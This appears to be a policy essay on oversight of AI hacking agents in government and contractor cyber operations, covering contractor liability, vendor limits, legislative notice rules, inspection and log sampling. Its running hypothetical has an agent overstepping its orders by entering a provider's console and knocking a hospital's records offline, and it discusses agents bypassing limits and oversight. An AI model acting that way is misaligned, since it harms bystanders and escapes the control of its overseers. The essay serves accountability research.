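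| Detailed, timely and tamper-proof logs | No express duty to keep logs |
| A narrower set of targets, where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Any foreign criminal group that meets the definition |
| Stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness | An optional bond |
| Stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits, including to Congress, and as much public disclosure as possible | Notice to the center and the Justice Department |

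Certification would probably change the most. It resembles the senior approval that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons but not for hacking agents. Like a legal review, it would have to specify which version of the model it covers. Stronger penalties could deter a company from launching an agent without a barrier around it, though they cannot deter the agent itself.

None of the eight items on the list requires an agent to stop and ask a person when it reaches a choice that the order does not settle, and none provides anything for victims.

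### Objections to the program

The administration bases its case on the scale of the crime. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, and American police can't reach most of the criminals. Companies also have skilled people and run much of the infrastructure that criminals use. CSIS welcomes the idea and suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

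Picking targets may be the hardest part. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) describes how Russian intelligence services have tolerated, protected and sometimes recruited criminal hackers without fully controlling them. CSIS adds that North Korean state hackers steal money and that some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side. It estimates that separating criminals from spies could take months of intelligence work. The presumption in the memorandum avoids that delay but allows more mistakes, and a mistake could lead to a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state.

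Speed also conflicts with coordination. Leiserson doesn't want a company to wreck a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment, so other agencies must check each operation first. That check uses up the time that hiring companies was supposed to save. A faster AI agent would make this worse, since it would spend a larger share of its time waiting for clearance.

*License to Hack* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns of retaliation. When American authorities disrupted a Chinese hacking network called Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded their opponent with traffic and stopped only when they learned it was the FBI. A private firm can't count on hackers backing off. The paper also warns that a prosecution could force a company to reveal its exploits in court. That worry is reasonable, since the judge in the NSO case penalized the company for failing to hand over its source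 code.

Crowell & Moring expects AI tools to outpace human oversight and expose companies to liability "at machine speed". A company could avoid much of this risk by making its agent stop for human approval, though it would then have less to offer than its competitors.

### What protects a contractor in court

A company in the program would rely first on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for authorized activity "of" an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. Cooper and Chertoff find that no court has directly decided whether this covers a private company working for such an agency. The memorandum requires government control partly to try to bring such work under the exception. But the memorandum cannot change the statute, as Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told IST's panel.

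The main defense against civil claims comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.*, a 1940 Supreme Court case. A contractor built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the altered current washed away part of a family's land. The Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out the government's will, provided that the government had validly authorized the work and the contractor had not exceeded that authority.

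In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Court held that a contractor loses this protection if it breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had hired an advertising company to send recruiting text messages to young people who had agreed to receive them. The company passed the job to a subcontractor, and some recipients, including a man of about 40, said they had never agreed.

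Contractors also usually have to wait until after trial to appeal a ruling that rejects this defense. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), immigration detainees sued the company that ran their detention center over unpaid and barely paid work. A trial judge rejected the company's *Yearsley* defense, and the company tried to appeal immediately. The Supreme Court ruled that it could not, because *Yearsley* is a defense against liability, not a right to avoid trial. A hacking contractor that loses on this point early in a case would therefore usually have to go through trial, and perhaps disclose its tools, before a higher court could review the ruling.

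Builders have their own defense from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned because his escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is protected from state-law claims over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

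That test suits a gateway built to an agency's detailed plan, but it suits a commercial AI model badly because no official specified how the model should behave when a route is blocked. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and so expresses no view about the design of the escape hatch. Buying a general AI model by name is much the same. A developer that had seen its model act outside its authorized scope in tests would also have to tell the government about those results.

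In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a claim by a soldier whom a suicide bomber had badly injured at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, and the Army had faulted Fluor's supervision. Cooper and Chertoff take the decision to mean that contractors cannot claim sovereign immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. The dispute was over whether federal law displaced the soldier's state-law claims, but the decision has the same implication for hacking contractors. If a company that departs from its orders is not protected even in a war zone, it is unlikely to be protected in a program against fraud gangs.

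All of these defenses favor contractors that follow the government's instructions. Bailey told the panel that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion, but AI agents are attractive mainly because they use discretion. A contractor may also weaken its defense by proposing the plan itself. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused *Yearsley* protection to a company that had designed its own method of destroying seized fireworks, after an explosion killed five workers.

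### Whose breach it is when the agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose that the agency's minister hires an American company to copy the four mailboxes, that American law applies, and that the agent opens the provider's console.

| What happened | Whose breach | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| The order excluded the provider, the company told the agent so, and the agent went in anyway | The company's | Probably none under *Yearsley* |
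| The order allowed any route, including the console | The agency's, if it had no power to allow this | *Yearsley*, unless the agency lacked that power |
| The order did not mention the provider | Disputed | Weak, because nobody authorized the step |
| An agency officer ran the agent, and the builder's gateway met detailed specifications that overlooked the console | The agency's | *Boyle*, if the builder disclosed the dangers it knew of |
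| An agency officer ran the agent, and the gateway did not work as specified | The builder's under its contract; the agency still exceeded its order | None for the builder |
| The developer replaced the model although the contract fixed the version | The developer's under its contract; whoever ran the agent still exceeded the order | None for the developer |

The company in the first case would argue that it had done everything right, but the defense depends on whether the government authorized the act, not on the company's good intentions. Campbell-Ewald had someone else send the messages, and that did not preserve its protection. Cooper and Chertoff reach the same result for agents that bypass their limits or human oversight, since these would "by definition" operate outside government supervision.

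A company that loses the defense could still win the case, because the hospital would have to prove negligence or meet the terms of a statute. The company would have a decent answer to a negligence claim if it had tested this version of the agent, put a gateway around it and stopped it within a minute, but not if it had seen the agent stray in six of 300 practice runs.

If the order did not mention the provider, the agency would probably argue that the company needed permission for every step, and the company would probably argue that it had permission for anything useful. This dispute helps the victim, because a step that nobody ordered or authorized has no government protection. Companies will therefore want broad orders, much as officers do under Britain's operation-wide authorizations. The directors should resist this, because a broad order would shift losses from the agent's mistakes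 from the company to bystanders.

The government can also ask a court to dismiss a suit against a company if the case would expose state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit on that ground against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly planned flights for the CIA's secret prisoner transfers. Cooper and Chertoff also note that the memorandum doesn't address state criminal law, foreign law, insurance or indemnification (a promise by the government to cover the company's losses). CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year. That would attract more companies but remove much of their financial reason to keep agents within scope when the agents are least proven.

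International law may hold the state responsible even where domestic law holds the company responsible. Under Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a company's acts count as the state's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority. The rule on exceeding instructions then applies to the company as it does to an agency. Otherwise, the demanding control test for private groups applies. The memorandum promises "complete oversight and control", which helps companies claim the American exception but makes it harder for the United States to deny responsibility for what the companies' agents do.

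### Whether a vendor should be able to refuse

A company that sells a model can also limit what the customer does with it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over such limits. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and by early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

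In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

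Neither limit covered hacking foreign computers, so the June reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations are consistent with the company's position. The reports also suggest that its limits would not have constrained the mail-server operation.

The Pentagon argues that a commander with a lawful order should not have to wonder whether a supplier approves of it. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither chooses a software company's executives. If vendors wrote their own limits, the same operation might be possible with one model and forbidden with another. A refusal partway through an operation could also be dangerous, for example if an agent stopped while restoring a server.

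Anthropic's argument was partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that current models were not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer knows things about its model that a customer may not. The law also lags behind in places. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so "any lawful use" of a hacking agent permits much that the Pentagon would not let a drone do without senior approval. Contracts are also voluntary, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can buy from another. The US government could have done that without punishing Anthropic.

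NSPM-11 requires military AI to respect the chain of command, which is closer to the Pentagon's view. It also has a rule on terminating contracts, though officials could already cancel most federal contracts for the government's convenience. Threatening to cancel gives officials leverage before an operation, but cancelling during one might leave them without the model they were using.

Much of the conflict would disappear if vendors put their limits in the contract and gave up any power to interfere once an operation had begun. A minister who knows a model's limits in advance can plan around them, as with a missile's range. But a vendor that can switch off an agent at will shares command of the operation without being publicly accountable for how it uses that power.

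An agency that runs the model on a classified network loses an outside check that has worked at least once. In the Claude Code spying campaign, Anthropic made the only recorded decision to stop when it banned the attackers' accounts. It could do that because the requests passed through its own servers. No vendor can interrupt an agent on a classified network, so somebody inside the government has to watch it instead.

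## Whether oversight bodies can keep up

Officials who watch an agent from inside the government have a stake in how its operations look. Democracies therefore give part of the job to oversight bodies outside the operating unit, such as legislative committees, inspectors general or commissioners. How much they can find out depends on their review capacity, which consists of notice that an operation happened, access to the records, the technical skill to understand them, and enough time to do so while their findings still matter. Agents put the most strain on notice and time, but they may leave better records than people do, which would make access more valuable.

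### Notice to Congress

The U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which governs the armed forces, obliges the secretary of defense to tell Congress about some hacking soon after it happens. Section 395 requires written notice of any "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after the operation. The notice goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. An operation counts as sensitive only if it meets three conditions:

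1. The armed forces carry it out.
2. They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organization or a country, and the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities with it.
3. Officials rate the likely collateral damage, intelligence consequences, political retaliation or unwanted detection as medium or high, or the secretary decides to report it anyway.

Both defensive and offensive operations can qualify. Covert actions, in which the government hides its role, are exempt and are reported to the intelligence committees under a separate law.

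If Cyber Command, not a spy agency, had run the mail-server operation, it would not have met the second condition, because copying mail is not meant to cause an effect. That would still be true after the agent had taken the hospital's records offline. The third condition covers operations that "result in medium or high collateral effects", but an operation must meet the second condition as well. The secretary's power to report an operation anyway has the same limit. Section 395 therefore requires no notice when an agent turns spying into disruption, which is when the committees would most want to know.

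The third condition also depends on estimates that planners usually make before launch. They can estimate the damage from an approved exploit against a known server, but for an agent they have to guess what route it will take. If they assume the agent will stay on the mail server, they will rate the risk as low.

The law professor Ashley Deeks points out in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020) that two states could escalate a confrontation a long way in 48 hours, especially if both use autonomous systems. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours on AISI's hardest range. At that pace, an agent could finish three such attacks in a row before notice of the first was due.

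### What counts as one operation

Suppose an agent has orders to blind an air-defense brigade and enters 30 networks in four countries to do it. Section 395 does not define where one operation ends and the next begins. It refers to the plan "associated" with an operation, which suggests one operation per plan. But under the section it also matters whether the United States is already fighting the target country, and the answer may differ among the four.

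If the 30 intrusions are one operation, the military could argue that the 48 hours start only when the last one ends, so the committees might receive their first notice of a six-month campaign in the seventh month. If they are 30 operations, the committees could receive 30 notices, or none. Suppose each intrusion has a 3 percent chance of detection, which planners would probably rate as low. An officer who rated each intrusion separately could honestly report nothing, even though the chance that the target discovers at least one is about 60 percent, if the risks are independent.

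A better rule would require one notice per order, sent within 48 hours of the first effect, with a list of the networks entered. The military would send another notice whenever the agent entered a network outside the order. The secretary could probably adopt this rule without new legislation, because section 395 lets the secretary set the notice procedures. The secretary must tell the committees about any change to those procedures 14 days in advance.

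The U.S. Code partly fills the gap by also requiring the secretary to brief the same committees every quarter on military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. A military version of the mail-server operation should therefore come up in a briefing, but perhaps three months later and alongside the quarter's other operations.

### Tools that the military does not class as weapons

Section 396 of Title 10 requires the secretary of defense to send the defense committees, every quarter, the combined results of legal reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon". The secretary must also report within 48 hours when forces use a cyber capability as a weapon after a military department has approved it for that use.

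Neither report covers tools that the military never classes as weapons. Many hacking tools are never classed as weapons, for the same reasons that they don't go through legal review. Under section 395, Congress may still hear about an operation that uses one of these tools, but not about the tool itself.

The 48-hour duty also has a gap for agents. It covers the use as a weapon of a capability "approved for such use". If the military approves an agent only for getting into networks and the agent then wipes a server, it has arguably acted as a weapon, but without the approval that triggers the notice. Read literally, section 396 would not require a report, though it would if forces had deliberately done the same damage with an approved weapon.

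| Case | Section 395 | Section 396 | Quarterly briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with approval as a weapon disables a foreign military server, with a medium risk of retaliation and no acknowledged war | Notice within 48 hours | Notice within 48 hours | Yes |
| A military agent sent only to copy mail takes a hospital offline | No duty | No duty | Yes |
| An intelligence agency's agent does the same | No duty | No duty | No; the intelligence committees have their own rules |
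| A private company's agent does the same to a fraud gang's host under the August 2026 memorandum | No duty | No duty | No clear duty |

### Inspection in Britain

Inspectors who can open individual files depend less on these definitions. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees how more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence agencies and the police, use powers such as interception and hacking. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), his oversight covers both inspection and authorization by judicial commissioners. His office's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* reports 386 inspections, or about two for every three authorities, though inspectors probably visit the intelligence agencies more often than local councils.

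An inspector with the minister's order and the agent's log could find the login to the hosting provider's console even if no one had reported it. The inspector would need some technical skill to recognize that the console's address was the provider's and not the company's. For technical advice, the commissioner has a Technology Advisory Panel, which Computer Weekly describes as six experts under the computer scientist Muffy Calder. The panel's advice "cannot constrain any decision of the Judicial Commissioners", according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*.

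In spring 2025, IPCO published two documents on AI. IPCO (2025) says its interest is limited to how authorities use AI with their investigatory powers, particularly where this affects privacy or widens surveillance. One of the documents is the panel's framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool. IPCO says the framework covers a model's whole life, from the first idea to the use of its results, and focuses on models built from data.

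That focus suits a model that sorts intercepted messages. With a hacking agent, inspectors also have to ask what it may do to other people's computers. The mail-server agent could pass a privacy assessment because it copies only four mailboxes, then restart the machine that holds the hospital's records. IPCO could adapt the framework fairly easily, since inspectors who already ask about each stage of a model's life cycle could also ask which version ran and how often it exceeded its scope in tests.

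Oversight is slow in Britain too, at least for Parliament. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* (2025) opens with a letter to the prime minister dated July 24, 2025, and ministers laid the report before Parliament on December 16, almost two years after the earliest events it covered. An agency could easily have replaced its AI model several times in that period, so Parliament would learn little about the model in use from a public finding about an earlier version.

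### The double black box

Deeks argues in a 2020 essay that autonomous hacking tools could further weaken legislatures that already have little say over the use of force. Legislators may not know that a tool exists, because budget laws seldom describe weapons in detail. Congress struggled for months to see National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 on offensive cyber operations. Legislators who see such documents may not understand the technology, and even insiders sometimes misunderstand it. In 2013, the American government admitted that it had misdescribed a telephone surveillance program to the supervising court, partly because different parts of the NSA had no shared understanding of how the system worked.

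Her 2025 book extends the argument to AI across national security, and she summarizes it in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. It comes down to three steps:

1. Secrecy hides an agency's acts from outsiders, who must rely on what officials tell them.
2. Officials often cannot tell why an AI system acted as it did.
3. So overseers get neither a direct view of events nor a reliable explanation of them.

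The second step treats why a model gave a command and whether it gave it as one question. Even if nobody knows why, a log can still show that the model gave the command, and an inspector mainly needs the log to decide whether an agent went beyond its scope. Human operators are hard to read too, because they forget, talk off the record and protect each other. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators eventually traced nearly every sampled message to its author, which they would be unlikely to manage with 1,200 human conspirators. Deeks herself conceded in 2020 that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit afterwards than people.

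The machine record also has weaknesses, including the false outputs in that inquiry. The opacity that worries Deeks matters most when overseers try to predict what an agent will do. A log can show that an agent opened the console on Tuesday, but overseers have to rely on tests to judge whether it will do so again, because nobody can tell by inspecting the model.

The first step of Deeks's argument is stronger. A log helps an overseer only if the agency hands it over, and agencies decide much of what committees see. The size of an agent's record makes secrecy worse in a way that the black-box image doesn't capture. An agency could leave a committee about equally uninformed by giving it a ten-page summary or a record like the Hugging Face messages, which one person would need about 1,170 hours to skim. So secrecy and AI do compound each other, as Deeks says, but for hacking agents the volume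 of the record may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of understanding how the model works.

To help overseers, Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk AI in national security, modeled on the law for covert action, and to create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, agrees that reports to Congress would help but objects that rules for covert action assume separate, identifiable acts, whereas an AI system that supports commanders may run all day. This objection is weaker for hacking. Even if an agent runs all day, its entry into a new network or its deletion of a file is a separate event that a log can record, and Congress could require notice of those events. Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff have the skill to judge the reports, a concern that applies fully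 to hacking.

### A proposal to notify legislatures

Malik and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that governments notify a legislative committee when they deploy autonomous hacking systems. The duty would cover systems that can start a cyber operation without a person approving each attack in real time. It would apply to offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure, but not to purely defensive tools.

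The notice would confirm that the government had identified the responsible unit and commander, and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also state the target scope and foreseeable side effects, but omit the underlying evidence. It would go to a committee with access to secrets, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee or the American intelligence committees, within 72 hours of authorization. The committee could question the technical staff behind the review in closed session and publish a redacted summary. The proposal relies on this questioning because a false written statement is easy to make, and keeping false testimony consistent over several rounds of questioning is much harder.

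Most of the committees could not lawfully receive the notice today. Malik and colleagues compare six countries and find that the laws giving committees access to secrets often exclude current operations. Britain's committee may consider a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing. Australian law bars its committee from reviewing any particular operation. The proposal borrows from Canada, where a minister can block a review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation.

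The proposal is weaker on the United States. It contrasts the 48-hour notice that Congress gets of raids against named people with only a quarterly briefing on hacking. This overlooks section 395, which has required 48-hour notice of sensitive cyber operations since 2017. The proposal would still add something, because its notice period would start at authorization and notice would not depend on officials rating the risk as medium or high. Its claim that no legislature has ever reviewed the authorization of an autonomous cyber weapon in advance cannot be checked, because any such review would be secret.

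Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a government could avoid the duty to notify by never completing the internal finding that triggers it, so they would have the authorization itself trigger the duty. This is a sensible change, but a single standing authorization could still cover hundreds of operations and produce only one notice.

The 72-hour deadline is also less strict than it looks, because an agent could finish an attack well within that time and the committee might learn of it only afterwards. The content of the notice is a larger problem. It describes what officials expected at the start, but the trouble with agents is what they do after that. In the mail-server case, the notice would have listed four mailboxes and no foreseeable harm to a hospital, if the duty to notify had applied to spying at all. A second notice, due whenever the agent left its scope, would probably be more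 useful than the first.

### The defense authorization acts for 2026 and 2027

The defense authorization act is the obvious place for such a duty because Congress passes one almost every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 has separate subtitles for cyber operations and for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act also directs the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI, according to Oktenli's Modern War Institute essay. The main duty in section 395 has the same wording in a later copy of the law, the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*.

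The act's new AI steering committee has no staff or budget of its own. The think tank LawAI notes that the committee need only meet once every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. LawAI expects that the committee's busy members may be tempted to delegate the work to people with less authority.

The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it. The incident reports would come closer than any existing requirement to a duty to tell Congress when an agent acts outside its instructions. But they might not cover hacking agents if the final text takes its definition of a weapon from Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyber capabilities.

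Another Senate bill, S. 4656, comes closer in its wording. As introduced, its list of worrying model behavior includes deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action" (U.S. Congress). The last phrase would fit the agent in the provider's console. The cyber operations part of a House subcommittee's draft for 2027 has two sections, one on the process for approving systems for use and one on cyber support for regional commands (House Armed Services Committee). The draft would also add AI to annual cybersecurity training. None of these provisions clearly requires notice when a hacking agent exceeds its authorization.

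### Staff, samples and AI tools for overseers

Political scientists distinguish "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators wait for complaints, from "police patrol" oversight, in which they look for problems themselves. Malik and colleagues cite a 1984 argument that legislators prefer alarms because patrols take more resources. Alarms work badly for state hacking because a victim such as a hospital doesn't know whom to complain about, so somebody has to patrol. The number of operations is also likely to rise, because AI gives Cyber Command "greater speed and scale", as General Rudd told senators.

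More skilled staff would help with nearly everything else. Deeks suggests technical training for committee staff and a commission of independent experts with security clearances, for which she cites Britain's commissioner as a precedent. She also suggests that legislators watch the military test its systems. For agents, this could be the best use of a small staff's time. In an afternoon, two aides could see whether an agent requests approval before it accesses a simulated hospital's systems, and they would learn this before the operation instead of months later.

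Staff can't read every log, but a random sample may be enough to detect breaches. Suppose a command runs 1,000 agent operations a year and the agent leaves its scope in 2 percent of them, or 20 operations. If an inspector picks 50 logs at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is about 64 percent. With 150 logs it is about 95 percent. Roughly 150 logs would also be enough if the command ran 10,000 operations, because the sample size depends mostly on how common the breaches are. At two hours per log, reading 150 logs would take one person about seven and a half weeks.

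A sample of that size would reveal that the command has a problem, but it would include only about three of the 20 breaches and would probably miss the one that took down a hospital. Random sampling therefore needs to be combined with a rule that inspectors see every case in which the network traffic shows an address outside the order. A simple program can check for such addresses.

AI tools could read the logs outside the sample. Suppose a tool checks all 1,000 logs, catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 3 percent of the clean logs. Inspectors would have about 47 logs to read, less than a third as many as in the sample, and would find 18 of the 20 breaches.

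Those error rates are invented, and an oversight body would have to measure the real ones, which it could do by planting fake breaches in the logs and counting how many the tool finds. The body should also choose the tool, since an agency that supplied it would be helping to evaluate itself. Agreement among several copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right. When Malik and colleagues had three copies of a language model classify the powers of their six committees, the copies agreed unanimously on 30 of 36 points but exactly matched the human classification on only 53 percent.

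Neither method works if the hacking unit decides which logs the inspectors get. Even OpenAI, which was cooperating, first gave its outside investigators an incomplete set. An oversight body needs the right to draw its own sample from the complete archive, or at least from a full list of sessions kept in a form the agency cannot edit.
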